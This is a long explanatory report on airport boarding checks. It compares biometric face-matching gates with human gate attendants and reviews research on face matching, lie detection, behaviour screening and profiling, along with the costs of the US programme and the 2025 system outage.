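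Face matching saves time at US passport control because officers no longer have to scan each passport or take fingerprints from most returning visitors, work that held up the whole queue. The U.S. Travel Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the 2025 rule, saying that biometrics reduce bottlenecks for travellers. The department's analysis supports this claim for arrivals but not for boarding.

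### What the US programme costs and who pays

Airlines and airports buy the cameras, and CBP runs the matching service. In 2020 the department expected a camera set-up to cost $5,000 to $20,000 per gate, or $12.5 million to $50 million for the roughly 2,500 departure gates nationwide. Miami's contract works out at up to $70,000 per gate, probably because a full installation also needs barriers, software and support.

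McCarthy's *The Business Case for Biometric Air Exit* presented estimates from the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate for 20 cost scenarios. Equipment for capturing biometrics made up 1 to 12 percent of lifetime costs, while officers and other staff made up 36 to 85 percent. McCarthy also listed longer queues and flight delays among the possible drawbacks. Longer queues also concerned airports because the directorate estimated that retail sales fall by 1 percent for each minute less that passengers spend among the shops.

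Staffing CBP's early trials cost about $838,000 a year, with two officers working for an hour on each of 18 daily flights. CBP said it did not have enough officers to do this nationwide. Having airlines run the cameras removes most of that cost from the government's budget.

The department estimates costs of $1.63 billion and savings of $765 million from 2017 to 2029, a net cost of $860 million in 2024 dollars. These totals also cover arrivals, cruise passengers and people who walk across land borders, so they overstate what the boarding gates cost. All of the savings come from people entering the country, so none come from the boarding gates. Congress authorised up to $1 billion for the programme from fees on H-1B and L-1 work visas, which employers sponsor.

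The department therefore justifies the gates on security grounds, though it did not put a dollar value on the security benefit. Its estimate of the time lost is small compared with the old forecast. About 99 million people a year use biometric exit, so a cost of less than 12 cents each comes to under $12 million a year.

Airlines take part voluntarily, and the department argues that they will do so only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. Their participation is some evidence that the gates are worth having, though not necessarily for their speed, since airlines have also shown interest in using the same cameras at bag drops and lounges. The department expected to cover 97 percent of departing air travellers by 2024 but had not reached that by October 2025. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, but airlines would have had a strong reason to catch up quickly if the gates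 reliably halved boarding times.

### What happens to the attendants

British Airways has said since its first American trials that staff remain part of the process. CIO Africa's *British Airways runs trials for biometric technology* reported that customer service agents would still be on hand at Orlando. In Los Angeles, the manager in charge of the airline's airport design said that frontline colleagues would always be "at the heart of our operation". These are statements of intent, as is the later one about freeing staff for complex enquiries. The airline has not published figures on how attendants use the freed time.

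In its 2020 analysis, the department said that airlines and airports had not needed extra staff or training during the trials, but by 2025 it was counting both as costs. Its paperwork estimate assumes that an airline employee is busy for the same 3.42 seconds as each passenger, which adds up to about 94,000 hours a year. That equals about 45 full-time jobs nationwide, very few compared with the number of people who staff gates. The estimate measures added work and gives no evidence that the gates have freed any staff.

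There seems to be no public evidence that an airline has cut or moved attendants because of biometric gates, but the worked example shows how one could. On the smaller flight, the gates cannot shorten boarding, but one attendant might be able to supervise two of them and do the work of two people at desks, which would save wages. How many attendants an airline can cut or move depends on how many passengers the system fails to recognise, since each of them needs an attendant, and on whether the airline wants someone free to watch the queue.

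### When the system fails

An airline also needs attendants when the technology stops working. Late on Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled MUSE, a system from the American company Collins Aerospace that lets several airlines share the same desks and gates. Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025) describes it as the basis of check-in, boarding and baggage systems for airlines worldwide. The attack affected Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin. It hit the software that check-in desks and boarding gates run on, not face matching.

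Staff went back to processing passengers by hand. Rolls-Royce's *The hard questions organisations must ask before the next 'black-screen day'* says that processing capacity collapsed almost instantly and that some airlines wrote out boarding passes and tracked bags on whiteboards. But two days after the attack, Bloomberg's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025) quoted Heathrow as saying that "the vast majority of flights" were operating, though Atack (2025), in *Three European airports hit by Collins Aerospace cyberattack*, reported delays and cancellations there on the Monday.

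British Airways kept operating on a backup system while the cyberattack affected other airlines at Heathrow, according to the Wikipedia article *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*. Collins was still restoring its software on 24 September, when Berlin's airport was struggling, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

A biometric gate can fail in more ways than a desk with a barcode scanner, because it needs a working camera and a connection to the matching service as well as the airline software that both use. If only the face matching fails, the fallback is easy. Attendants at Miami can switch a gate back to barcodes, and under the US rule, airlines board passengers manually until the system works again. CBP then records each person's departure by name, without a biometric confirmation, and does not hold the missing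 photograph against a foreign passenger.

If the shared software behind the biometric gates fails, as it did in September 2025, the barcode scanner may stop working too. Attendants then have to check names against a list and compare every passport with its holder, which is slow and can only be sped up by adding staff. An airline that had used biometric gates to run each flight with fewer attendants would then be short of staff, and its remaining attendants would be out of practice at checking passports.

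## Catching people who travel as someone else

An impostor travels on another person's genuine document or booking. Modern passports are hard to alter, so someone who cannot travel under their own name may use the real passport of a person who looks similar, as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains. Nobody knows how many people do this. At a gate without a camera, the main defence is the attendant, who compares the traveller's face with the photograph. Psychologists have tested this task for decades, and most people do it badly with strangers.

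### How often people accept the wrong face

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known test of professionals at the Sydney Passport Office and reported it in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*. They sent 34 students, posing as applicants, to the desks of 30 officers. For each applicant, a photograph appeared on the officer's laptop for ten seconds. It showed the applicant about half the time and another student otherwise. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs of other students and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate.

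The test was easier than real work in some ways. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a group of 17 students, whereas a real impostor can search more widely. But the applicants did not know which photograph was on the screen, so the officers had no nervous behaviour to go on, though it is unclear how much that would have helped.

Two years later, White and colleagues gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs taken years apart. The two groups were about equally accurate, and together they correctly judged 71 percent of the pairs showing the same person and 89 percent of those showing different people. Individual officers' scores across the tests ranged from below 70 percent to perfect, so White and colleagues recommended choosing staff by aptitude. An airline could do this too, but matching faces is a small part of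 an attendant's job.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, cite a larger study in which passport officers did better than novices, but they say that most of the evidence points the other way.

If gate attendants rejected 6 percent of rightful passengers, as the Sydney officers did, they would stop 25 people on a flight of 420, and the flight would leave late. Attendants must therefore accept doubtful faces more readily than the officers did, so they probably miss more than 14 percent of impostors.

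Experiments show that people comparing faces become more likely over time to accept them as a match. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, modelled their task on a passport queue. Eighty students each compared 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. The screen displayed the number of people left in the queue and a dial that showed whether the student was keeping up with a target that ranged from two to ten seconds per face.

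Hurrying lowered accuracy by about seven points at four seconds compared with ten, but time spent on the task did more harm. The students caught 74 percent of the mismatches in the first 40 pairs but only 53 percent in the last 40, hardly better than chance. Over the same period, the share of genuine pairs they accepted rose from 66 to 81 percent. They had become readier to answer "same" but no worse at telling faces apart. A second experiment with 60 students found the same drift, but the fall in mismatches caught, from 63 to 54 percent, was not statistically significant. Boarding one full single-aisle flight would take roughly two hundred comparisons.

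The cause of this drift is unclear, but people miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25 percent of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50 percent when they made up a tenth. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that the effect grew when the two photographs were taken further apart in time. Telling participants after each answer whether they were right also made the effect worse.

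Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested whether professionals also miss more false identity cards when these are rare. Their first experiment had 78 participants, 24 of whom had checked identity cards for a living for at least a year. Both the professionals and the other participants missed more when false cards were rare. The experiment had only about eight professionals at each level of rarity, so it could have failed to detect a modest advantage for them, but two further experiments with passports and moving video gave the same result.

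Impostors at a real gate must be far rarer than one in ten, which should make attendants miss an even larger share of them. But mistakes in the laboratory have no consequences, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people made fewer errors when errors had consequences.

### What the camera does better

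Software does not tire or become less alert after seeing many genuine passengers, and its threshold for accepting a match stays where the operator sets it. The best algorithm in NIST's boarding simulation let through one stranger in 3,333 and turned away about one rightful passenger in 770. The officers in Sydney accepted one false photograph in seven and rejected one genuine photograph in 17.

These figures are not quite comparable, because an impostor would pick the passport of someone who looks like them, and NIST did not choose its strangers for their resemblance to a particular passenger. But the gap is so large that good software almost certainly catches more impostors than an attendant does.

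A biometric gate is therefore good at stopping a stranger who is using someone else's travel documents. Gates like Heathrow's domestic ones are an exception, because they would accept a stranger who had used the same boarding pass at security.

### When the attendant reviews the machine's decision

When a passenger gets a red light, the attendant decides whether to let them board. For these passengers, and for US citizens who decline the camera, the reliability of the check depends on how well the attendant does it.

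In its 2025 rule, U.S. Customs and Border Protection argued that people and machines help each other to compare faces, citing a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), that study got perfect accuracy by combining the judgement of one forensic face examiner with that of an algorithm. This result does not carry over to a boarding gate, because facial examiners are specialists who reliably outperform ordinary people. The examiner and the algorithm also made their judgements separately, whereas an attendant who looks up after a red light already knows the machine's answer.

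Newer experiments in which people see the system's answer have been less encouraging. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing a verdict from a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. Participants were 65.3 percent accurate alone and 78.9 percent accurate with help, so they would have done better by always accepting the system's verdict. When the system was wrong, many people who had been right changed their answer, and accuracy on those pairs fell by 31 to 45 percent, depending on how long the faces stayed on the screen.

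Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs and told participants that it was more than 99.9 percent accurate, yet no participant matched its perfect score. Some participants saw the system's similarity score, while others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally, but those who saw only the verdict became more likely to call any pair a match, which risks letting impostors through. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing staff the score, whereas a boarding gate with a green and a red light shows the attendant only the verdict.

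In their first 2026 paper, Kokje and colleagues found that showing a similarity score as well as the verdict made people trust the machine more, including when it was wrong. Their second paper tested a different remedy, in which 86 participants first judged each pair of faces on their own and saw the machine's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were 93.2 percent accurate, marginally better than the machine's 92.5 percent, but not significantly better than when the machine's answer appeared from the start.

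These experiments differ from boarding because nobody at the gate reviews a green light, so when the machine wrongly accepts an impostor, there is no human judgement for it to bias. A red light means only that the software found no match, which could be due to an old photograph, a bad camera angle or a different person. The closest laboratory equivalent to a red light is in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, where some pairs were labelled as inconclusive by the system. Participants caught only 40 to 69 percent of the mismatches among these pairs.

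The more accurate the software, the more seriously an attendant can take a red light. Suppose, for illustration, that one passenger in 10,000 is an impostor. The best algorithm in NIST's simulation would wrongly stop about 13 rightful passengers for each impostor, so about one red light in 14 would be a real catch. NEC's algorithm from October 2018 would wrongly stop about 129, so about one in 130 would be. An attendant who has just waved through dozens of people with poor photographs will expect the next red light to be another false alarm. Better software therefore helps catch impostors partly by reducing false alarms.

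Attendants at least avoid the hardest version of this task, picking a person out of a list of similar faces found by software. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained participants got more than half of such lists wrong, and passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better.

### What can still defeat the match

Both people and machines have trouble telling close relatives apart. Mueller and colleagues mention Shamima Begum, a London schoolgirl who left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport to join Islamic State. (They say she flew from Heathrow, but it was Gatwick.) No published test shows how often a boarding gate would accept one sister in place of another, but the rate must be lower than for identical twins and higher than for strangers.

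A second weakness is the reference photograph. Software can blend two people's faces into one picture, called a morph, that resembles both. If a government puts a morph in a passport, either person may be able to get through the gate with it, even if the gate is working properly. An attendant comparing the passenger with the same picture would probably accept it too.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* is a continuing test of software that looks for such blends, with results last updated in January 2026. It measures how many morphs the software catches and how often it wrongly flags genuine photographs, which matters because a passport office cannot question large numbers of honest applicants. Detectors generally do much better on morphs made with software their developers have seen than on unfamiliar ones. Having officials take the photograph themselves is more dependable. American gates have some protection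 of this kind, since the gallery can include pictures that border officers took, whereas a gate that relies only on the passport chip uses whatever picture the passport office accepted.

Somebody could also try to fool the camera with a mask or another person's photograph. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), Ngan, Grother and Hom tested software that looks for signs of this in ordinary images, without special sensors. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, the best of the 82 algorithms caught most attempts in the laboratory, and combining several worked better still. An attendant beside the camera may also notice a mask if they are looking.

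NIST tests how well software handles twins, morphed photographs and spoofing separately from ordinary matching (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*). An airport that buys software because it ranks high at matching therefore doesn't know how well the gate would resist a mask or a doctored photograph.

### The American count of impostors

CBP says that face matching has caught more than 2,000 impostors since 2018, or roughly 300 a year, all of them using genuine documents. They were trying to enter the country at ports of entry where an officer was present. The rule gives no figure for how many the officers would have caught without the software, and nobody can count the impostors who got past both the officers and the software.

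For departures, CBP gives two other figures. Its exit trials helped to identify 444,552 people who had overstayed their visas and 12,669 who had originally entered without inspection. (Another passage of the same rule puts the second group in the "hundreds", perhaps because CBP updated only one of the two.)

Neither figure counts impostors. Someone who overstays a visa and then flies home on their own passport should pass the face match. Their travel records show that they left too late, which can bar them from returning for years. CBP could have identified many overstayers without a camera, because it already compares airline passenger lists with arrival records. The photograph adds proof that the person on the list was the one who left.

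The rule also says that the cameras help identify criminals and suspected terrorists who are leaving on someone else's documents, but it gives no number. There may have been few to find, since people leaving usually have less reason to hide their identity than people trying to enter. The procedure could also hide them, because if an impostor gets a red light and the attendant accepts the passport, the impostor boards and nobody records a detection. The 2,000 catches are good evidence that the software can spot impostors, but they do not show that boarding gates have done so.

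### Swapped boarding passes and people without tickets

A boarding pass doesn't prove that the person holding it is the passenger who booked. Two passengers in a shared departure lounge can therefore swap passes and try to board each other's flights, which Heathrow's domestic gates are meant to prevent. Attendants who only scan barcodes will see valid passes, and the headcount on each flight will match the manifest because both seats are filled. The airline then has the wrong person recorded on each flight, and one of them may have evaded a travel ban.

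| Check at the gate | What happens to someone with a swapped pass |
|---|---|
| Barcode only | They board, because the pass is valid |
| Barcode and passport | The attendant should notice that the names differ |
| American biometric gate (TVS) | Red light, unless the software mistakes them for someone booked on the flight |
| Heathrow domestic gate | Red light, because the face differs from the one recorded with that pass at security |

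If the two passengers swap passports as well as boarding passes, the names will match, and the attendant can only catch them by comparing faces. Swapping is the clearest case in which a biometric gate improves on a barcode scanner. The gate improves less on an attendant who opens every passport, as attendants do on international flights.

Identity checks also fail when a person bypasses them. In November 2024 a woman flew from New York to Paris on a Delta flight without a boarding pass. Prosecutors said she walked past gate staff who were busy with other passengers, and the crew discovered her during the flight. In 2025 a jury convicted her of being a stowaway.

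A camera on a stand would probably not have stopped her, because it can only reject people who stand in front of it. If she had done so, she would almost certainly have got a red light, because she was not booked on the flight and so would have had no photograph in its gallery. A barcode scanner would also have stopped her if she had been made to use it. She got through because nobody made sure that each person who passed the desk had completed a check. A gate with doors that admit one person at a time would have made it much harder to skip the check, whether it read faces or barcodes.

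In December 2025 a man reportedly flew from Heathrow to Oslo without a ticket. Face matching at a biometric gate would very likely have caught him if he presented someone else's boarding pass, but if he walked through with a group, only a barrier or a watchful attendant would have helped.

Two people can try to pass through a barrier on one biometric match. Sensors can detect some of these attempts, and so can an attendant watching the doors. If both fail, the second person boards without being examined by the software, even though it identified the first correctly. The crew might still find the extra person by counting heads.

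## How well trained people notice suspicious behaviour

An attendant who watches the doors for people slipping through also sees the passengers, and may notice that something is wrong with one of them. A passenger may be hiding an intention, such as a plan to attack the aircraft, which the attendant would have to infer from how the passenger looks and behaves. Other problems are visible to anyone, such as a passenger who is drunk, ill or distressed, or a child who seems afraid of the adult they are with.

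Most studies of how well people infer hidden intentions find that they do it badly. There is little research on how well they notice visible problems. No published study seems to have measured how much of either boarding attendants notice, so conclusions about them have to rely on studies of students, police officers and security staff.

### How well people detect lies

Most of the research is about lying, because a passenger with a hostile plan would probably have to lie if asked about it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged in real time, without aids or training, whether somebody was lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and recognised 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies.

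This means they mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies. If an attendant with the same skill boarded a flight of 420 passengers, one of whom was lying, the attendant would wrongly suspect about 163 people and have slightly less than an even chance of suspecting the liar.

Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. Confidence was not related to accuracy either. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which individual scores clustered around 54 percent. The best scorer reached about 75 percent, no better than the luckiest person in a group that size would have scored by guessing. Passport officers differ enough at matching faces for an employer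 to gain by picking the good ones, but an airline could not staff its gates with people who are unusually good at detecting lies, because there seem to be hardly any.

One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes a survey that asked people in 58 countries how to tell when someone is lying. The most common answer, given by 64 percent, was that liars look away. The same review reports that 73 percent of 99 British police officers gave that answer too. But *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of studies have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Honest people also look nervous when they are anxious, as *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out, and travellers have many reasons to be anxious at an airport.

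These experiments differ from a departure gate in two important ways. First, about half the statements in most of them were lies, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using Bond and DePaulo's data. If only one statement in 100 were a lie, the same people would score about 61 percent overall because they are better at recognising truths, but they would still suspect 39 percent of honest speakers. Second, participants usually had little to lose, whereas a real attacker might be frightened enough to show it. The US government relied on this second point to defend its own programme.

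### The American behaviour-detection programme

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checkpoints at US airports, began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. Pairs of behaviour detection officers, trained to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, watched the checkpoint queue and gave passengers points for each sign they saw. When a passenger's points reached a threshold, the officers carried out a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the points then passed a second threshold, or if the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

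According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), SPOT cost about $900 million between 2007 and 2012, when it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. GAO looked at two years of results from 49 of those airports. Officers had picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or about 0.6 percent of those picked out. The recorded grounds for arrest included drugs, outstanding warrants, false documents and undeclared currency. TSA officials could not say whether any case had a link to terrorism, because other agencies rarely told them how their investigations ended.

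The officers also disagreed about whom to refer. In a typical month's work, some made no referrals and others made as many as 26. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said colleagues could interpret certain signs differently.

The best evidence for SPOT came from a study published by the Department of Homeland Security in 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers officers had chosen by their behaviour with 71,589 they were supposed to choose at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition of "high-risk". This result would strongly support watching passengers' behaviour if it were sound.

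GAO gave several reasons to doubt the comparison between passengers chosen for their behaviour and those chosen at random. The officers knew which passengers were the random ones and may have searched them less carefully. Some officers ignored the selection procedure, and at one airport they called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. The points system also distorted the count of arrests. Passengers chosen for their behaviour already had some of the points needed for a police referral, while the random ones started at or near zero, so the police saw far fewer of the random passengers and had less chance to arrest them.

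When GAO reanalysed the data, 18 of 41 signs were more common among high-risk passengers, but 20 were more common among other passengers for at least one outcome. GAO also considered the records too unreliable to settle the question, so the reanalysis is weak evidence both for and against the signs.

The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It called parts of the analysis "misleading" and said that GAO had overlooked supportive research that the department had withheld from publication for security reasons. It also argued that laboratory studies of lying have little bearing on airports, that its officers talk to passengers as well as watch them, and that SPOT is meant to detect fear and stress rather than lies. GAO replied that it had read the studies the department supplied, that some of the published research involved high stakes, such as police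 interviews with an accused murderer, and that officers talked to passengers only after choosing whom to stop.

The department was right that laboratory studies of lie detection are a poor test of screening at a checkpoint. That weakens the evidence against SPOT, but the department still had to show that the programme worked. Fear is also a poor sign of hostile intent, because many harmless passengers are afraid.

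The TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened the list of signs to 36. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), auditors checked all 178 sources the agency cited for the new list. They accepted three, which supported eight of the signs. Most of the rest were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. In a separate review that year, GAO found that the TSA had no data on whether the programme was effective. The agency told Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi (2025), in *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience*, that as of May 2023 it was updating its methods in light of recent research and other countries' experience.

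### Watching for a crime about to happen

In some newer studies, participants look at someone without questioning them, which is closer to what an attendant could do. Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, searched 14,812 records for experiments on whether police or security staff can see a threat coming, and found only four that met their criteria.

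In one experiment, police officers and students watched two people with backpacks and tried to identify which one was carrying an unstable device. Both groups were right half the time, no better than guessing. In another, officers were worse than students at telling who was hiding a handkerchief. In a third, both groups did slightly better than chance at spotting a concealed handgun. Officers clearly outperformed the public in only one of the four studies, scoring 55.7 percent to the public's 49.6 percent. In that study, both groups watched real security footage that stopped before a possible crime.

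Krüger and her co-authors, who work for police organisations in Germany, Spain and Switzerland, describe more encouraging results. In a Swiss study, students, recruits, police officers and detectives could all pick out thieves on video before the theft, and the detectives did best. Feijoo-Fernández led a Spanish study at a large airport, where people breaking the law moved and communicated differently from other airport users. Signs of bodily stress did not distinguish the two groups.

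This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. A thief has to look for a bag and get close to it, which affects how they move, whereas a passenger planning to attack an aircraft needs only to queue and board like everybody else. The Spanish team also could not rule out that some of the people they classified as innocent had broken the law undetected.

### Asking questions instead of watching

The strongest evidence that trained staff can catch people with something to hide comes from a trial of a different method. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested a short interview called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. The agent chats with the passenger to put them at ease, asks open questions, and then asks for details the passenger ought to know if the answers are true. For example, the agent might ask someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the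 station to the university. The agent repeats this on about three topics and watches whether the passenger becomes evasive. Because each passenger gets different questions, a liar cannot rehearse the answers.

Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* describes a trial involving 162 security agents at major European airports. The researchers randomly chose 79 of them for two weeks of training. The others kept to the usual interview, a fixed list of questions during which agents look for suspicious signs. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers turned up among the real ones, at a rate of about one in 1,000. Each had a false background story and a week to prepare it. Dando's *Airport security measures aren't good enough*, in The Conversation, adds that they also had valid tickets and a record in the airline's database. They earned £60, and another £60 if they got through.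 The agents did not know which passengers were mock passengers.

Agents using the new interview caught 66 percent of the mock passengers, while those using the usual one caught less than 5 percent. Both kinds of interview took about three minutes. The new method did not become less effective in the months for which the researchers gave figures. A slide presentation also called *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015) gives its detection rate as 63 percent in January 2012 and 74 percent in June.

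This is impressive, especially since few of the passengers were lying. But there are good reasons not to expect the same success with real attackers. The mock passengers were 18 to 27 years old and were lying about their backgrounds. An attacker who really is a student visiting a cousin could answer every question about that truthfully and lie only about the plan. Mark Frank, a psychologist whom Bower quotes, also points out that the mock passengers knew nobody would arrest them, so the agents using the usual method may have had no fear to notice. The trial may therefore understate how well the usual method works against someone who is terrified.

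It is also uncertain how often the interview flags honest people. Agents using either method judged fewer than 1 percent of real passengers deceptive, but the researchers could not tell which of those passengers were lying.

Ormerod and Dando have a commercial interest, since a company markets the method, and no independent team seems to have repeated the trial. In Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), the researcher Judee Burgoon wanted more validation before any airport adopted the method, while another researcher, Tim Levine, thought airports should start at once and keep measuring. Two airports kept using it. According to the slides, agents had screened more than three million passengers this way by 2015 and had disrupted a paedophile ring, but the slides give no details of that case.

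In their follow-up study, *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*, Dando and Ormerod (2020) surveyed 120 passengers flying from Heathrow to the United States during the trial to find out whether they would put up with the questions. Passengers said about 200 words to the agent in the new interview and about 26 in the usual one. Those who had the new interview enjoyed it more and were more likely to recommend the airline.

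Boarding attendants could not use this method on every passenger. The interviews took place before or during check-in, and one person spending three minutes with each of 420 passengers would need 21 hours. A gate attendant has a few seconds per passenger and asks few questions, so the check at the gate is more like the methods that failed than the one that worked.

### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

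Even a skilled observer will mostly flag innocent people if the thing they are looking for is rare enough. How common it is among everyone checked is called the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the share of real cases that staff detect and f the share of harmless passengers they flag by mistake, then:

Share of flagged passengers who are real cases = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose staff detect 60 percent of real cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is far better than people do in lie-detection experiments. If one passenger in a million is a threat, staff will flag on average 0.6 real threats and about 10,000 harmless people per million passengers, or about one real threat for every 16,700 people flagged. For a problem that affects one passenger in 500, the same staff would be right about once in every nine flags.

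The table adds two rows for the structured interview, assuming that it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest passengers.

| What staff look for | Base rate | Detected | Wrongly flagged | Real cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, by skilled observation | 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% | 1% | 1 in 16,700 |
| Attacker, by structured interview | 1 in 1,000,000 | 66% | 0.5% | 1 in 7,600 |
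| Mock passenger in the trial | 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 0.5% | 1 in 9 |
| Visible problem | 1 in 500 | 60% | 1% | 1 in 9 |

Attackers are almost certainly rarer than one in a million people. About 1.3 billion people went through checkpoints at the SPOT airports in 2011 and 2012, so that rate would have meant about 1,300 attackers in two years. At a lower rate, false alarms would outnumber real cases by even more.

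Flagging people can still be worthwhile, depending on what happens next. Asking 16,700 people a friendly question might be justified if it stopped an attack, but searching them, making them miss their flights or having police interview them would do much more harm. By the same calculation, better skill helps most when it reduces false alarms. Cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would multiply the share of flags that are correct by ten, while raising detection from 60 to 100 percent would less than double it.

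### The ticket agents on 11 September 2001

People who trust staff instincts sometimes cite Michael Tuohey, a US Airways ticket agent in Portland, Maine. On the morning of 11 September 2001 he checked in two of the hijackers, Mohamed Atta and Abdulaziz al-Omari, and let them through. He later said that Atta's angry look had unsettled him, and that he had reproached himself for thinking the pair looked like Arab terrorists.

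At Dulles airport near Washington, another agent did mark two more hijackers, the brothers Nawaf and Salem al-Hazmi, for extra scrutiny, partly because one had no photo identification and could not understand English. Under the procedures of the time, the airline only had to keep their checked bags off the aircraft until it knew they had boarded.

These cases show that an airline employee can suspect the right person, and that the suspicion achieves little if the rules give staff no useful way to act on it. They can't show how reliable such suspicions are, because nobody recorded how many harmless passengers gave agents the same feeling that week, and Tuohey described his after he knew what Atta had done. His suspicion also rested partly on ethnic appearance, which would have been an equally strong reason to stop many innocent men. Both agents worked at check-in, where they had longer to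 talk to passengers than an attendant has at the gate.

### Problems an attendant can see

Attendants are probably better at noticing visible problems such as drunkenness than at noticing attackers. Drunkenness causes slurred speech and an unsteady walk, whereas an attacker may show no outward sign. Visible problems are also much more common, and a mistake often leads to nothing worse than a short conversation. A US regulation forbids airlines to board anyone who appears intoxicated, so somebody has to look at passengers before they get on. Attendants can still misjudge, because mild drunkenness is easy to miss and a disability or low blood sugar can look like drunkenness.

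SPOT provides a little indirect evidence that officers watching a queue for terrorists also notice some drunk and disruptive people. In the 2011 study, most of the arrests among passengers whom officers had chosen by their behaviour were for something other than false documents or illegal items. The grounds included public intoxication, disorderly conduct and outstanding warrants. GAO's figures do not show how many drunk or disruptive people the officers missed.

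Human trafficking falls between the two kinds of noticing, because the crime is hidden but its effects on the victim may be visible. Since 2013 the US departments of homeland security and transportation have run Blue Lightning, a training programme for airline staff. In 2016 Congress required airlines to train cabin crew to recognise trafficking victims, and in 2018 it extended this to ticket and gate agents. Staff learn to look for passengers who do not hold their own travel documents, do not know where they are going, or let a companion answer every question for them. They are supposed to report their concerns to the authorities rather than confront anyone.

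Some of these signs are more informative than looking nervous, because they concern whether someone else controls the passenger. But a grandparent who speaks no English might also let a relative hold the documents and do the talking. There seems to be no public count of how many reports from trained airline staff led to a confirmed victim and how many were mistaken, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the training works.

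The best-known success came in 2011, before the programme began. An Alaska Airlines cabin crew member noticed a dishevelled girl travelling with a well-dressed older man and left her a note in the lavatory. The girl wrote back that she needed help, and the police met the aircraft. The crew member had a whole flight to watch the girl and find a way to ask her in private, whereas a boarding attendant has neither the time nor the privacy to do this.

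### Whom staff choose to suspect

Publicly known mistakes often involve families whose members do not look alike. In 2018 a Southwest Airlines agent in Denver asked Lindsay Gottlieb, a white basketball coach, to prove that her biracial one-year-old was her son, although she had his passport. The airline apologised. In 2019 Cindy McCain, the widow of Senator John McCain, reported a woman at Phoenix airport whose toddler was of a different ethnicity. She later said she had stopped a trafficker, but the police had found no evidence of a crime.

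In 2021 a Southwest crew member reported Mary MacCarthy, who is white, on suspicion of trafficking her biracial ten-year-old daughter, and police met them as they left the aircraft in Denver. MacCarthy later sued the airline. McCain was a passenger, and the other two cases involved a ticket agent and cabin crew, but gate attendants make the same sort of judgement.

A difference in skin colour between people travelling together is almost useless as a sign of trafficking, because it is common in ordinary families and there is no good reason to think it is much more common among traffickers and their victims. An attendant who treats it as a warning sign does not catch more traffickers and wrongly suspects adoptive and mixed-race families. Even a useful warning sign would produce mostly false alarms, since trafficking is rare among passengers at any gate.

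Specialist security staff make this mistake too. A TSA investigation at Newark in 2010 concluded that a manager had directed some profiling of passengers by race, ethnicity or nationality, and the agency fired the manager. At Boston, the department's inspector general found evidence of "appearance profiling" but no sign that officers had profiled by race to meet quotas. Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said they had seen profiling at their own airport, and seven others contacted GAO to report it. GAO did not verify these accounts.

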